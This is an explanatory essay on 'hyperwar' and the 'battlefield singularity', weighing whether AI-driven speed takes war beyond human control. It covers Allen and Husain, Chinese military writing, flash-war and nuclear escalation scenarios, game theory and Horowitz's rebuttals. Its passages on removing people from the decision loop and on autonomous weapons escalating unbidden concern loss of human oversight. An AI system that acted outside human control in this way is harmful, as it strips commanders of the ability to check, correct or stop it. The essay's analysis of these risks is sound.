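# Hyperwar and the "battlefield singularity": does AI make war too fast to control?

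## What hyperwar and battlefield singularity mean, and the case for fighting faster

"Hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity" are two names for much the same forecast, that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to decide and act so fast in war that people can no longer direct the fighting while it happens. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, gave "hyperwar" this meaning in "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. That November, Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that some Chinese military writers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with combat.

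Some readers of the forecast conclude that the faster side wins and that armed forces must adapt. Others fear that machine speed would take away the time leaders need to check a report or call an adversary before a crisis becomes a war. Still others think the danger is overstated or depends on things besides speed.

### The terms of the debate

Both ideas build on the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and tries to finish the cycle before the enemy does. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that, in this tradition, the advantage lies in completing the cycle "more skillfully and rapidly" than the adversary. Writing about hyperwar tends to focus on speed and leave out skill.

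The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in the cycle, and the American Security Project's *Hyperwar* illustrates each with an American system. A person in the loop approves each action. In Project Maven, for example, software picks out possible targets in drone footage and passes them to human analysts. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene, as with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode finds, assesses and fires at incoming threats by itself. A person out of the loop has no part in the action. The paper's example is LOCUST, a swarm of small drones too numerous for operators to steer one by one.

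Escalation can be inadvertent or accidental. It is inadvertent when one side deliberately does something without knowing it crosses a line that matters to the other, such as bombing a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a missile launches because of a fault or a crew shoots at the wrong aircraft.

### Allen and Husain's hyperwar

The word "hyperwar" is older than AI weapons. Husain and Allen explain in the later book *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century* that during the Second World War it conveyed the global reach of the fighting and its many simultaneous theatres. They kept the word, drawing on the Greek "hyper", meaning over or above, and defined it as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that the time for one cycle falls to almost nothing. People set broad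 aims, and machines then plan, execute and adjust, making thousands of separate decisions without further human approval. Allen and Husain considered the change as important as the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg.

They expected four effects, and each comes from some property that software has and officers lack.

The first is unlimited command capacity. An officer can take only so many decisions before he needs rest, and a tired one falls back on instinct. Husain and Allen cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who ruled wrongly on appeals when short of glucose, though the point hardly needs the judges. Software doesn't tire, and anyone who has one copy can run thousands on cheap hardware. A force would then never run short of decision-makers, at any level from the squad to the general staff. (It would also have thousands of decision-makers with the same faults,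 which the authors do not discuss.)

Perfectly coordinated action can let a smaller force beat a larger one by concentrating its strength at one point before the enemy can reinforce. A human staff needs a long time to choose the place, work out how the enemy might respond, assign targets and time the movements. If software does this planning, many sensors and weapons can converge, strike and scatter before the defender reacts. Enough of these attacks could wear down a much larger army.

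The third effect is simpler logistics. Armies have to feed, clothe and protect soldiers and evacuate the wounded, while robots, on this account, need mainly energy and ammunition. Today's remotely piloted drones do not bring the full benefit, because a distant pilot adds delay, depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and still suffers the stresses of war. The machine therefore has to make its own decisions. This is the weakest of the four claims, because machines break down and somebody has to repair them. Husain had reason to know this, since one of his company's products predicted machine failures.

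The last effect is the instant adaptation of missions. A soldier needs months of training for a new role, but a machine changes role when its program changes. In a 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain wrote that software lets armed forces improve existing weapons without long engineering cycles. Husain had made a related point about pilots in an August interview with C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that developers could train flying algorithms in simulation and then deploy them, and that a poorer enemy could field skilled "pilots" without paying for years of instruction. This was uncomfortable for an American audience because the United States had long been able to outspend everybody on training.

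### Why the slower side is supposed to lose

The case for hyperwar rests mainly on an argument about competition, which does not depend on all four effects. A person needs seconds or minutes to take in a situation and choose. As long as someone must approve every action, better sensors and computers cannot make the decision cycle shorter than that. An enemy that drops the requirement can act faster, leaving the slower side to respond to a situation that no longer exists. Each side must therefore give up human approval if it expects the other to do so, even if neither wants to.

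Husain told C4ISRNET that the decision cycle would become so short that people could hardly stay in the loop "in most places", though commanders would still supply the intent. He warned that American forces would suffer against faster enemies if humans kept too much control.

This argument is plainly right for some kinds of fighting. A ship's crew has no time to deliberate when a missile is seconds away, which is why the Phalanx gun has an automatic mode. Extending the argument from a gun to a campaign also requires assuming that the software decides about as well as the officer it replaces, and that human approval is what slows the decision cycle. Allen and Husain qualified the first assumption in 2018, writing that autonomous systems may outperform people "if developers of these technologies are to be believed".

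Husain, one of the two authors, founded and ran SparkCognition, a company that developed and sold AI. By 2018 Allen sat on its board, and the company's press published the book. When C4ISRNET asked what the US government should invest in, Husain named natural language understanding and predictive maintenance, among other things, and SparkCognition had a product in each. These interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the authors' confidence.

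Husain was also more cautious than his thesis suggests. He said in the same interview that giving up too much human control too soon would put transparency and safety at risk, and that victory would depend on finding the right balance between people and machines, though he offered no method for finding it. He thought people would still decide whether to start a war, and that a person might need to stay in the loop for pulling the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in low-intensity conflicts. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, restated the thesis and called for safer, more explainable AI. Later advocates have been less cautious. According to Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), AI will wholly control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

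The concept has also broadened. In the U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. They attributed its speed in almost equal parts to AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions, and said hyperwar speeds up detecting, deciding and acting even where people still control the weapons. This is much less demanding than the 2017 definition. A headquarters where officers approve every strike but software supplies the target lists falls outside the 2017 definition but arguably meets the broader one. Evidence that AI has made a headquarters faster therefore supports only the broader version, not the claim that human decisions have all but vanished from war.

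### The singularity in Chinese military writing

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, surveyed what Chinese officers, military academics and state media had published about AI.

The PLA was changing how it described modern war. Its planners think in stages, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), summarises them. Mechanization supplies modern weapons, and informatization digitizes and connects the data they produce. In the last stage, "intelligentization", AI manages data that people can no longer handle, automates weapons and speeds up decisions. The PLA had come late to informatization and, in Kania's account, feared falling a generation behind the United States again, but it also saw a chance to get ahead.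 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, warned that whoever does not disrupt will be disrupted.

The idea gained momentum after AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Scholars from the PLA's leading academies met to discuss what the win meant for command, and two writers in *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper, compared the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. The comparison overstates how closely Go resembles war, since Go players see the whole board and take turns. The match also showed the quality of a machine's judgment more than its speed, but speed was among the lessons Chinese writers drew from it.

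Kania's title comes from a passage reporting that certain PLA thinkers expected AI and joining people with machines to speed up decisions and operations until the human mind could not keep pace. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", holding ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, and people would plan, administer and command.

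Kania attributes the idea of a battlefield singularity, which Western writers have quoted ever since, to "certain PLA thinkers," but all three endnotes to the passage cite a single article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. He published it on a Chinese military website on 18 March 2016, within days of AlphaGo's victory. The wider worry had more support. Kania also cites Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, who wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that year about the challenges that the new era posed for command.

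If the human mind cannot keep up with the fighting, a supervisor on the loop cannot follow what he is supposed to supervise, and can only switch the system off or let it run. Kania raised this problem when she asked whether the American faith in human intuition would remain workable at machine speed. She also noted that PLA writers openly discussed taking people out of the loop.

Kania found no formal AI strategy in the PLA, whose thinking was still speculative and experimental, and she doubted that there was a consensus on removing people from decision-making. She also thought that the PLA's habits of command could make automation either more or less attractive. Its senior officers distrust their subordinates and like to bypass several layers of command and direct units themselves, so software that does the same might appeal to them. But they might also refuse to give a machine authority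 that they withhold from their subordinates. The PLA is also the Communist Party's army, and Kania noted that the Chinese company Tencent had recently taken two chatbots offline after they criticised the party.

### From speculation to doctrine

Within a few years the general idea had become official, though without the idea of a singularity. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, shows that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a text from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the leading model of future conflict. According to Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, PLA authors assumed that officers and AI would normally make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

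Recent PLA writers favor speed and insist on the commander's role. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found a steady interest in using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. One major general, Zeng Haiqing, wrote of "instant kills" and a shorter OODA loop. The articles gave little attention to the risk of escalation. Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that an April 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a turning point and described a rapid move to AI in combat as "inevitable".

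Articles in the same newspaper, *PLA Daily*, repeatedly state that a human decides. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the articles that explicitly leave final authority over AI-enabled operations with the commander, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled over those years, so the rise is less striking than it looks. Lim used a keyword search, and what an official newspaper prints may differ from what officers think or engineers build. Even so, the counts are hard to read as evidence that the army is coming to favor removing the commander. DT Next reported that one *PLA Daily* article described the preferred model as "humans plan and AI executes". This gives people a larger role than they have in Husain and Allen's version, where machines also plan.

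In recent PLA writing, the idea closest to the battlefield singularity appears in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Both writers are at the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, to react far faster than people can and to leave very little room for strategic manoeuvre. They also state the dilemma more directly than Allen and Husain did: if commanders keep the authority to fire, the weapons lose much of their power to deter, but if they hand it over, machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. Rong and Hu insist that AI must stay under human control, but they do not explain how that fits with the speed they predict.

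Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, treats the two terms as one. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he uses "singularity" for the situation in which people cannot keep up. Both terms do describe the same scenario, but "On Hyperwar" urges the US military to adopt a programme and lists things to fund, while Kania reports as an outsider on a debate in which she takes no side. Her report shows that somebody in the PLA had the idea, but not that the idea is true or that the PLA has acted on it.

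The American and Chinese versions do not independently confirm each other, because each side's advocates were partly drawing on the other side's plans. Kania found PLA researchers closely following the Pentagon's AI plans and borrowing American terms for human-machine cooperation. Husain cited the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017 as a reason for the United States to hurry.

### "Speed wins"

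By 2026, official American policy had adopted the language of speed. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, the secretary of war told the Pentagon's leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend.

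Most of the memorandum is about how quickly the department buys and installs AI, though this passage sounds like Allen and Husain's argument turned into an order and is easy to quote that way. The latest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive internal rules that delay projects, and seven "pace-setting" projects must each give a first demonstration within six months. Officials are to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive and to remove whatever causes delays in testing, certification or contracting.

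Of the seven projects, Agent Network is the most relevant to the speed of combat. It is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain. The memorandum sets no rule for what role a person must have in a decision to attack.

Adopting AI quickly is different from fighting quickly. A navy could install a new model every month and still have an officer approve each shot, and the Phalanx can fire by itself without the newest model. The case for hyperwar concerns the pace of fighting, so it does not directly support a 30-day deadline for software. But a department that fields a model within a month of its release has little time to test how it fails, and the faster the system then acts, the less chance anyone has to catch a failure in use.

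## The argument that machine speed makes unwanted war more likely

Advocates of hyperwar ask who would win a war, but speed also affects whether one starts. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described this effect in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that the blog Athenarium reproduces. He wrote of a "premium on haste", the advantage of starting a war or, failing that, of retaliating quickly, and called it "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces".

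Schelling (1960) had already worked out this reasoning in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, and that a false alarm is dangerous because of what it leads somebody to decide. Leaders who receive an alarm can wait for better evidence if striking an hour sooner brings no advantage, but if it does, they are under pressure to act. They also know that the enemy's leaders feel the same pressure, which makes waiting look even riskier.

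His main historical example was the summer of 1914, in extracts that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints. Railways could carry an army to the border in a few days, so a country that mobilized late risked meeting the enemy before its troops were ready. The steps for getting ready were also the steps for attacking, and stopping a mobilization was dangerous.

Fast weapons do not create this premium by themselves. A missile from a Polaris submarine flew fast, but the submarine could hide, survive an attack and fire later, so nobody had to hurry. If both sides have forces like that, Schelling wrote, they can safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) says this idea arguably provided the intellectual basis for the arms treaties of 1972. The worry is that AI could make waiting dangerous again.

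### How much time is left to decide

The argument comes down to a subtraction:

decision time = time until harm is irreversible − time needed to detect, assess and report

In an invented example, an attack will do irreversible damage 60 minutes after it starts, and the defender's staff need 20 minutes to detect it, identify it and tell the leaders. That leaves the leaders 40 minutes to respond. If the attacker uses AI to plan and coordinate, and the 60 minutes shrink to 25, the leaders have only 5. If the defender then uses AI too, and cuts the staff's work to 5 minutes, the leaders have 20 minutes, which is still half of what they had at the start.

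The defender cannot recover the rest of the lost time by improving its software. Its staff used only 20 minutes to begin with, so even instant warning would leave the leaders with 25. But the argument holds only if attack times shrink by more minutes than warning times do. If the attacker had cut the 60 minutes only to 50, the same defensive AI would have left the leaders 45, more than they had before either side automated. This is why some critics reply that AI can add time.

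It also matters whether the five-minute assessment is accurate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a computer program that the Soviet KGB developed to compare the two superpowers' strength and alert Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to give it reports that matched their leaders' fears, and its output then reinforced those fears. Modern machine learning would not solve the problem, because there are no data from past surprise nuclear attacks from which it could learn the warning signs. Leaders who know this will want to use some of the time the machine saves to check its assessment.

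### Less checking and fewer messages

The most direct effect of a shorter decision time is that people check less. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, knew that the system was new and had little faith in it. He also doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles, and the early-warning radar crews he called saw nothing. Paul Scharre, who told this story on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said Petrov had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

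Petrov's case shows how an officer can use even a few minutes to judge a warning. The officer can check a second sensor, make a phone call and consider whether the attack makes sense, but with less time has to skip one of these. The case does not prove that hurried people get it wrong, because Petrov himself had only minutes.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a check on the machine either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that the operators had the final say on firing in both cases but believed the automated radar's incorrect readings. Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of trusting the system without question. Speed makes this bias harder to resist, since an operator with only seconds to decide can do little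 except accept or ignore the machine's output.

Rivals also exchange fewer messages when war moves at machine speed. Schelling suggested that a government could tell its adversary that an accident had happened and ask it to take no action until the situation was clear. This requires time for both governments to send the message, believe it and pass it down to their forces. The hot line that Washington and Moscow set up after the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would be of little use in a crisis that lasted five minutes.

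The two losses lead to different kinds of escalation. Without messages, a government may not learn in time that it has crossed a line, which is inadvertent escalation. Leaders who cannot check a warning may respond to an attack that never happened. This is accidental escalation because a fault or misreading set it off, even though someone ordered the response.

### Flash war

In a "flash war", fighting escalates before people make any decisions, rather than because they decide badly in a hurry. Scharre set out the idea in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), drawing on the stock market, where computers trading against each other have made prices plunge within minutes.

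The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

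High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, and because the selling program was set to sell faster when volume rose, it sped up as the price fell.

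At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. At the worst point the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9%, and roughly $1 trillion in share value had briefly disappeared. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back near sensible prices. Nobody had intended to crash the market, and the selling program had followed its instructions.

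A military version might begin with two groups of armed drones patrolling close to each other in a crisis. One drone swerves to avoid a collision. Software on the other side classifies the swerve as an attack and fires. The first side's network reports the loss to all its drones in the area, and they return fire. While an officer is still reading the first alert, the fighting has already moved on. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer gave a similar warning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), where the trigger could be as slight as a sensor mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. Engineers call systems like this tightly coupled, because one event leads straight to the next and leaves no time for a person to step in.

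The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that nobody wrote into any of them, but it doesn't show how likely this is with weapons. Trading programs meet on the same exchange all day, whereas opposing weapons seldom meet. That gives weapons fewer chances to go wrong, but it also means that no army can test its software against the enemy's before combat. Programmers can also forbid a weapon to fire outside a certain area or above a certain scale, while the selling program's owner set no such limit on price. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that large-scale machine warfare might be several decades away. Navies have had automatic air defenses since at least the 1980s and have seldom used the automatic modes in combat.

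The comparison with financial markets is most worrying when the machines need to be stopped. In June 2010 the SEC approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants military leaders to learn from this and build their own safeguards. But unlike a regulator, who can stop all the traders at once, a general can stop only his own side, and he may lose the battle if he pauses while the enemy continues.

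Schelling saw the same difficulty in nuclear alerts. Two countries that have gone on high alert after a scare may both want to stand down, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a good chance to attack. He proposed that they work out a schedule for relaxing together, and that they think about it before an emergency. A circuit breaker for war would need a similar agreement between enemies on when both sides' machines must stop and how each side can tell that the other's have stopped. Militaries also cannot undo a missile strike the way exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades of 6 May.

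Most flash wars would be accidental, starting from a fault or a misreading. Some could be inadvertent, for example if commanders order their drones to shoot at anything that jams them and the drones destroy a jamming aircraft that the enemy considers vital.

### Nuclear forces that cannot wait

AI might also speed up nuclear decisions even if it isn't used in nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if automation gives one side a large advantage in conventional war, or seems to, the weaker side may feel compelled to rely more on its nuclear weapons. They add that the more a country doubts its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept in automating its forces.

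Together, these claims describe how the speed of conventional war could lead to nuclear war. A country sees that its rival could destroy its headquarters and communications within hours, or believes that the rival's AI can now find its mobile missiles and submarines. It fears that if it waits to confirm an attack, it will have nothing left to retaliate with or no way to send the order. It therefore prepares to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's weapons land, or it authorizes officers or machines in advance to launch. A false alarm, or a conventional strike that looks like the start of a nuclear attack, can then start a nuclear war.

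The main precedent cited for this argument is Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected the light, radiation, shock or pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could send up rockets that would broadcast launch codes to the missile silos. A person would still make the final decision, though a far more junior one. The former officers disagree about how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service.

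Perimeter only partly supports the argument. It shows that a frightened nuclear power will consider delegating. But according to the officers, its purpose was to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to "use or lose" their missiles when a warning was ambiguous. With retaliation assured, the leaders could wait, though delegation also weakened control over the bunker.

Countries will probably differ in how willing they are to use AI in their nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a real attack. A government that fears missing an attack has more reason to want AI that raises the alarm early, but an alarm that goes off more easily is more often wrong. The United States is confident that its forces would survive a first strike, so it can be more selective about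 using AI. General Robin Rand, who then ran the air force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

A nervous nuclear power does not always seek faster weapons. Russia's response to American missile defenses includes Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo designed to get past them, though it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York.

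Escalation on this path can be inadvertent or accidental. It is inadvertent if an attacker wins quickly with conventional weapons and does not realize that the defender takes this for the start of a nuclear attack. It is accidental if a faulty sensor triggers a launch on warning, or if an officer with delegated authority acts on a mistake.

### Who shares the fear

People who study both armed forces have expressed this worry from the beginning. In *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017), published two months before her report on the PLA, Kania wrote that AI could "disrupt and destabilize" the military balance, though she thought the popular fear of killer robots premature. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defense scholars who feared that military AI could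 cause unwanted escalation. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in recent PLA articles. The two surveys covered different years and writers, and the most likely explanation is that the fear exists in China but is not widespread in what its officers publish.

More recent versions of the argument put more weight on nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make governments more likely to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several governments have pledged not to hand over these decisions, but the three authors doubt that every nuclear power would hold back, especially a weak one that was losing ground. They draw heavily on James Johnson's book *AI and the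 Bomb* (2023), including his warning that AI trained on human data will carry "the biases of states and designers" into weapons. They also grant that delegating to AI could make some decisions more rational.

In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that several new technologies, not only AI, make miscalculation more likely because they shorten the time available in a crisis and confront leaders with unexpected situations. Countries whose nuclear forces become vulnerable may respond by adopting launch on warning.

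These works give the argument less independent support than they seem to. The newer ones cite the older ones, and all of them reason from the Cold War and from accidents with simpler machines, because no war has yet started or spread in this way.

### Why rivals might automate anyway

Even if scholars on both sides can see the danger, their governments might not hold back, and a simple game shows why. Two rival states each choose whether to leave decisions to humans or automate them. In the table, a higher number is a better result, and State A's result is listed first.

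| | B keeps humans deciding | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans deciding, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating, because it can then outpace B. If B automates, A gets 1 by keeping humans deciding and 2 by automating. Automating is therefore better for each side whatever the other does, so both automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping humans deciding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it restates the argument for hyperwar. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Scharre quotes, raised A's problem when he asked how America should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them faster.

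If a state that automates alone runs a serious risk of starting a war by mistake, its payoff might be 2.5 rather than 4. A state whose rival holds back then does better to hold back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5, and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual automation is also stable, because a state whose rival has automated still gets 2 by automating and only 1 by holding back. The outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

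A flash war needs automated forces on both sides, so the risk of one should reduce the 2s, the payoffs when both states automate, more than the 4, the payoff for automating alone. If the 2s fall to 0.5 and the 4 stays the same, the game becomes chicken, in which each state wants to automate only if the other doesn't, and each has a reason to go first and make its choice look final. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if accidents cut the 4 below 3 and the 2s below 1. Anyone who thinks flash war likely and one-sided automation reckless is describing this last game, in which no treaty is necessary as long as governments believe these are the payoffs.

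In the version with two stable outcomes, governments have to believe each other, and automation makes this hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a weapon waits for a person's approval depends on its software. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state that automates retaliation to frighten its enemy cannot prove that it has done so. A state that wants to reassure its enemy has the same difficulty proving that it requires human approval, and it could break its promise with an overnight software update.

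## The argument that the danger is overstated or depends on other things

Some scholars accept that AI will speed up parts of war but doubt that speed by itself makes an unwanted war more likely. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the 2019 paper that supplied much of the case for worry. Horowitz (2026) restates those worries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, then gives reasons to think people exaggerate them. He thinks the outcome depends on how far people trust the machines and on how safe a nuclear state believes its forces to be.

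He admits that AI is too new in nuclear forces for anyone to make a strong empirical claim about its effects, "or even a weak one". His argument is based on reasoning about incentives and psychology, as were most of the warnings he answers.

### Faster warning

AI can give leaders more time to decide as well as less. In the earlier hypothetical example, leaders started with 40 minutes. AI shortened the attack by 10 minutes but also shortened their own staff's assessment by 15, so they ended up with 45.

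Horowitz applies this to early warning. Missiles have become faster, but software that recognizes a launch sooner could give leaders back some of the time they have lost for making decisions. Using Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate thought, he expects leaders with a few more minutes to deliberate more.

He also answers the objection that there is no data from real nuclear attacks to train the software. Human watch officers have never seen one either, and they learn from the same simulations. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, he said the right comparison is with whatever did the job before. A missile launch is also a fairly distinct event to look for, whereas VRYAN, the KGB's program, had the much harder task of judging the whole balance of power.

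The extra time is useful only if someone uses it to check the software. In the example the leaders gain only five minutes, so if the staff spend longer than that repeating the software's work by hand, the leaders end up with less time than they had before. The staff would have good reason to check, because every warning of a surprise nuclear attack so far has been false. While such attacks remain this rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. An enemy may also feed the software false data, which is one reason Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, does not expect AI to end strategic surprise.

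War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary combat, where systems flag likely targets faster than people can verify them. If the software shows a commander only the target it ranks highest, he can't weigh the alternatives. The article proposes making such systems display competing hypotheses, even if that loses some of the time they save.

### Too much trust and too little

Whether people check a machine's output depends on how much they trust it. If a program is right 80% of the time and its users treat it as right 95% of the time, they will let through errors they could have caught. This is automation bias, and better programs can make it worse, because people are more likely to stop checking a system that is right nine times out of ten than one that is right half the time.

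Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. People begin by overrating it. He considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability, since a military might rely on software for early warning before it is ready. Disappointments and accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles when breech-loaders and repeaters were already mature. In a nuclear crisis, officers who distrusted their software might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people reach calibration, where their trust matches how well the technology performs.

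Horowitz presents this as a rough model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a period of hype, and a little excess distrust might be useful in a system that detects missile attacks. A bigger problem, which he doesn't discuss, is that calibration takes time and AI keeps changing. Officers who have learned the weaknesses of one model may have to start again with the next, and the Pentagon's plan to field commercial models within 30 days of release would repeatedly put them in that position.

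Experiments suggest that the same group can also both overtrust and undertrust AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45%.

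The 45% is hard to interpret, because someone who keeps an answer may be confident in it. The number of trials behind the figure is also close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include people whose first answer the AI had confirmed. The gap between cadets and the public looks more reliable, though the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when young people had much more practice with AI.

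*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's advice reduced this distrust and made participants evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. However, no lives were at stake in the experiments, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than a tired crew would.

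Distrusting a machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Unlike Petrov, who was right to doubt his machine, the crew should have believed theirs. A person in the loop therefore helps only if he can tell when to believe the machine.

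### Leaders who want to keep control

Leaders rarely want to hand a launch decision to a machine, because they would give up the chance to change their minds. Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who taught him as an undergraduate. Reiter's book *Untied Hands* argues that leaders control escalation better than most theories assume because they want the final say and keep ways out. Brenner likewise expects that the more a decision matters, the less willing people will be to leave it to machines alone. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

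These promises cover less than they seem to. As Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review, a government could launch on warning, or authorize its officers in advance to fire, and still believe that humans were in control.

A leader who expects to lose his missiles or his life in the first hour also has a harder choice, because he gives up control if he delegates and may lose any chance to retaliate if he waits. Horowitz bases his central claim on this problem, arguing that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. This is Schelling's reasoning about the Polaris submarine, that a force can wait if it can survive an attack.

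Small nuclear forces are the main concern, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each mobile missile launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying every launcher is about 0.5% for a large force of 50 (0.9^50), but about 35% for a force of 10. Real attempts would not be independent, since one failed data link could spoil many of them and one good sensor could expose many launchers.

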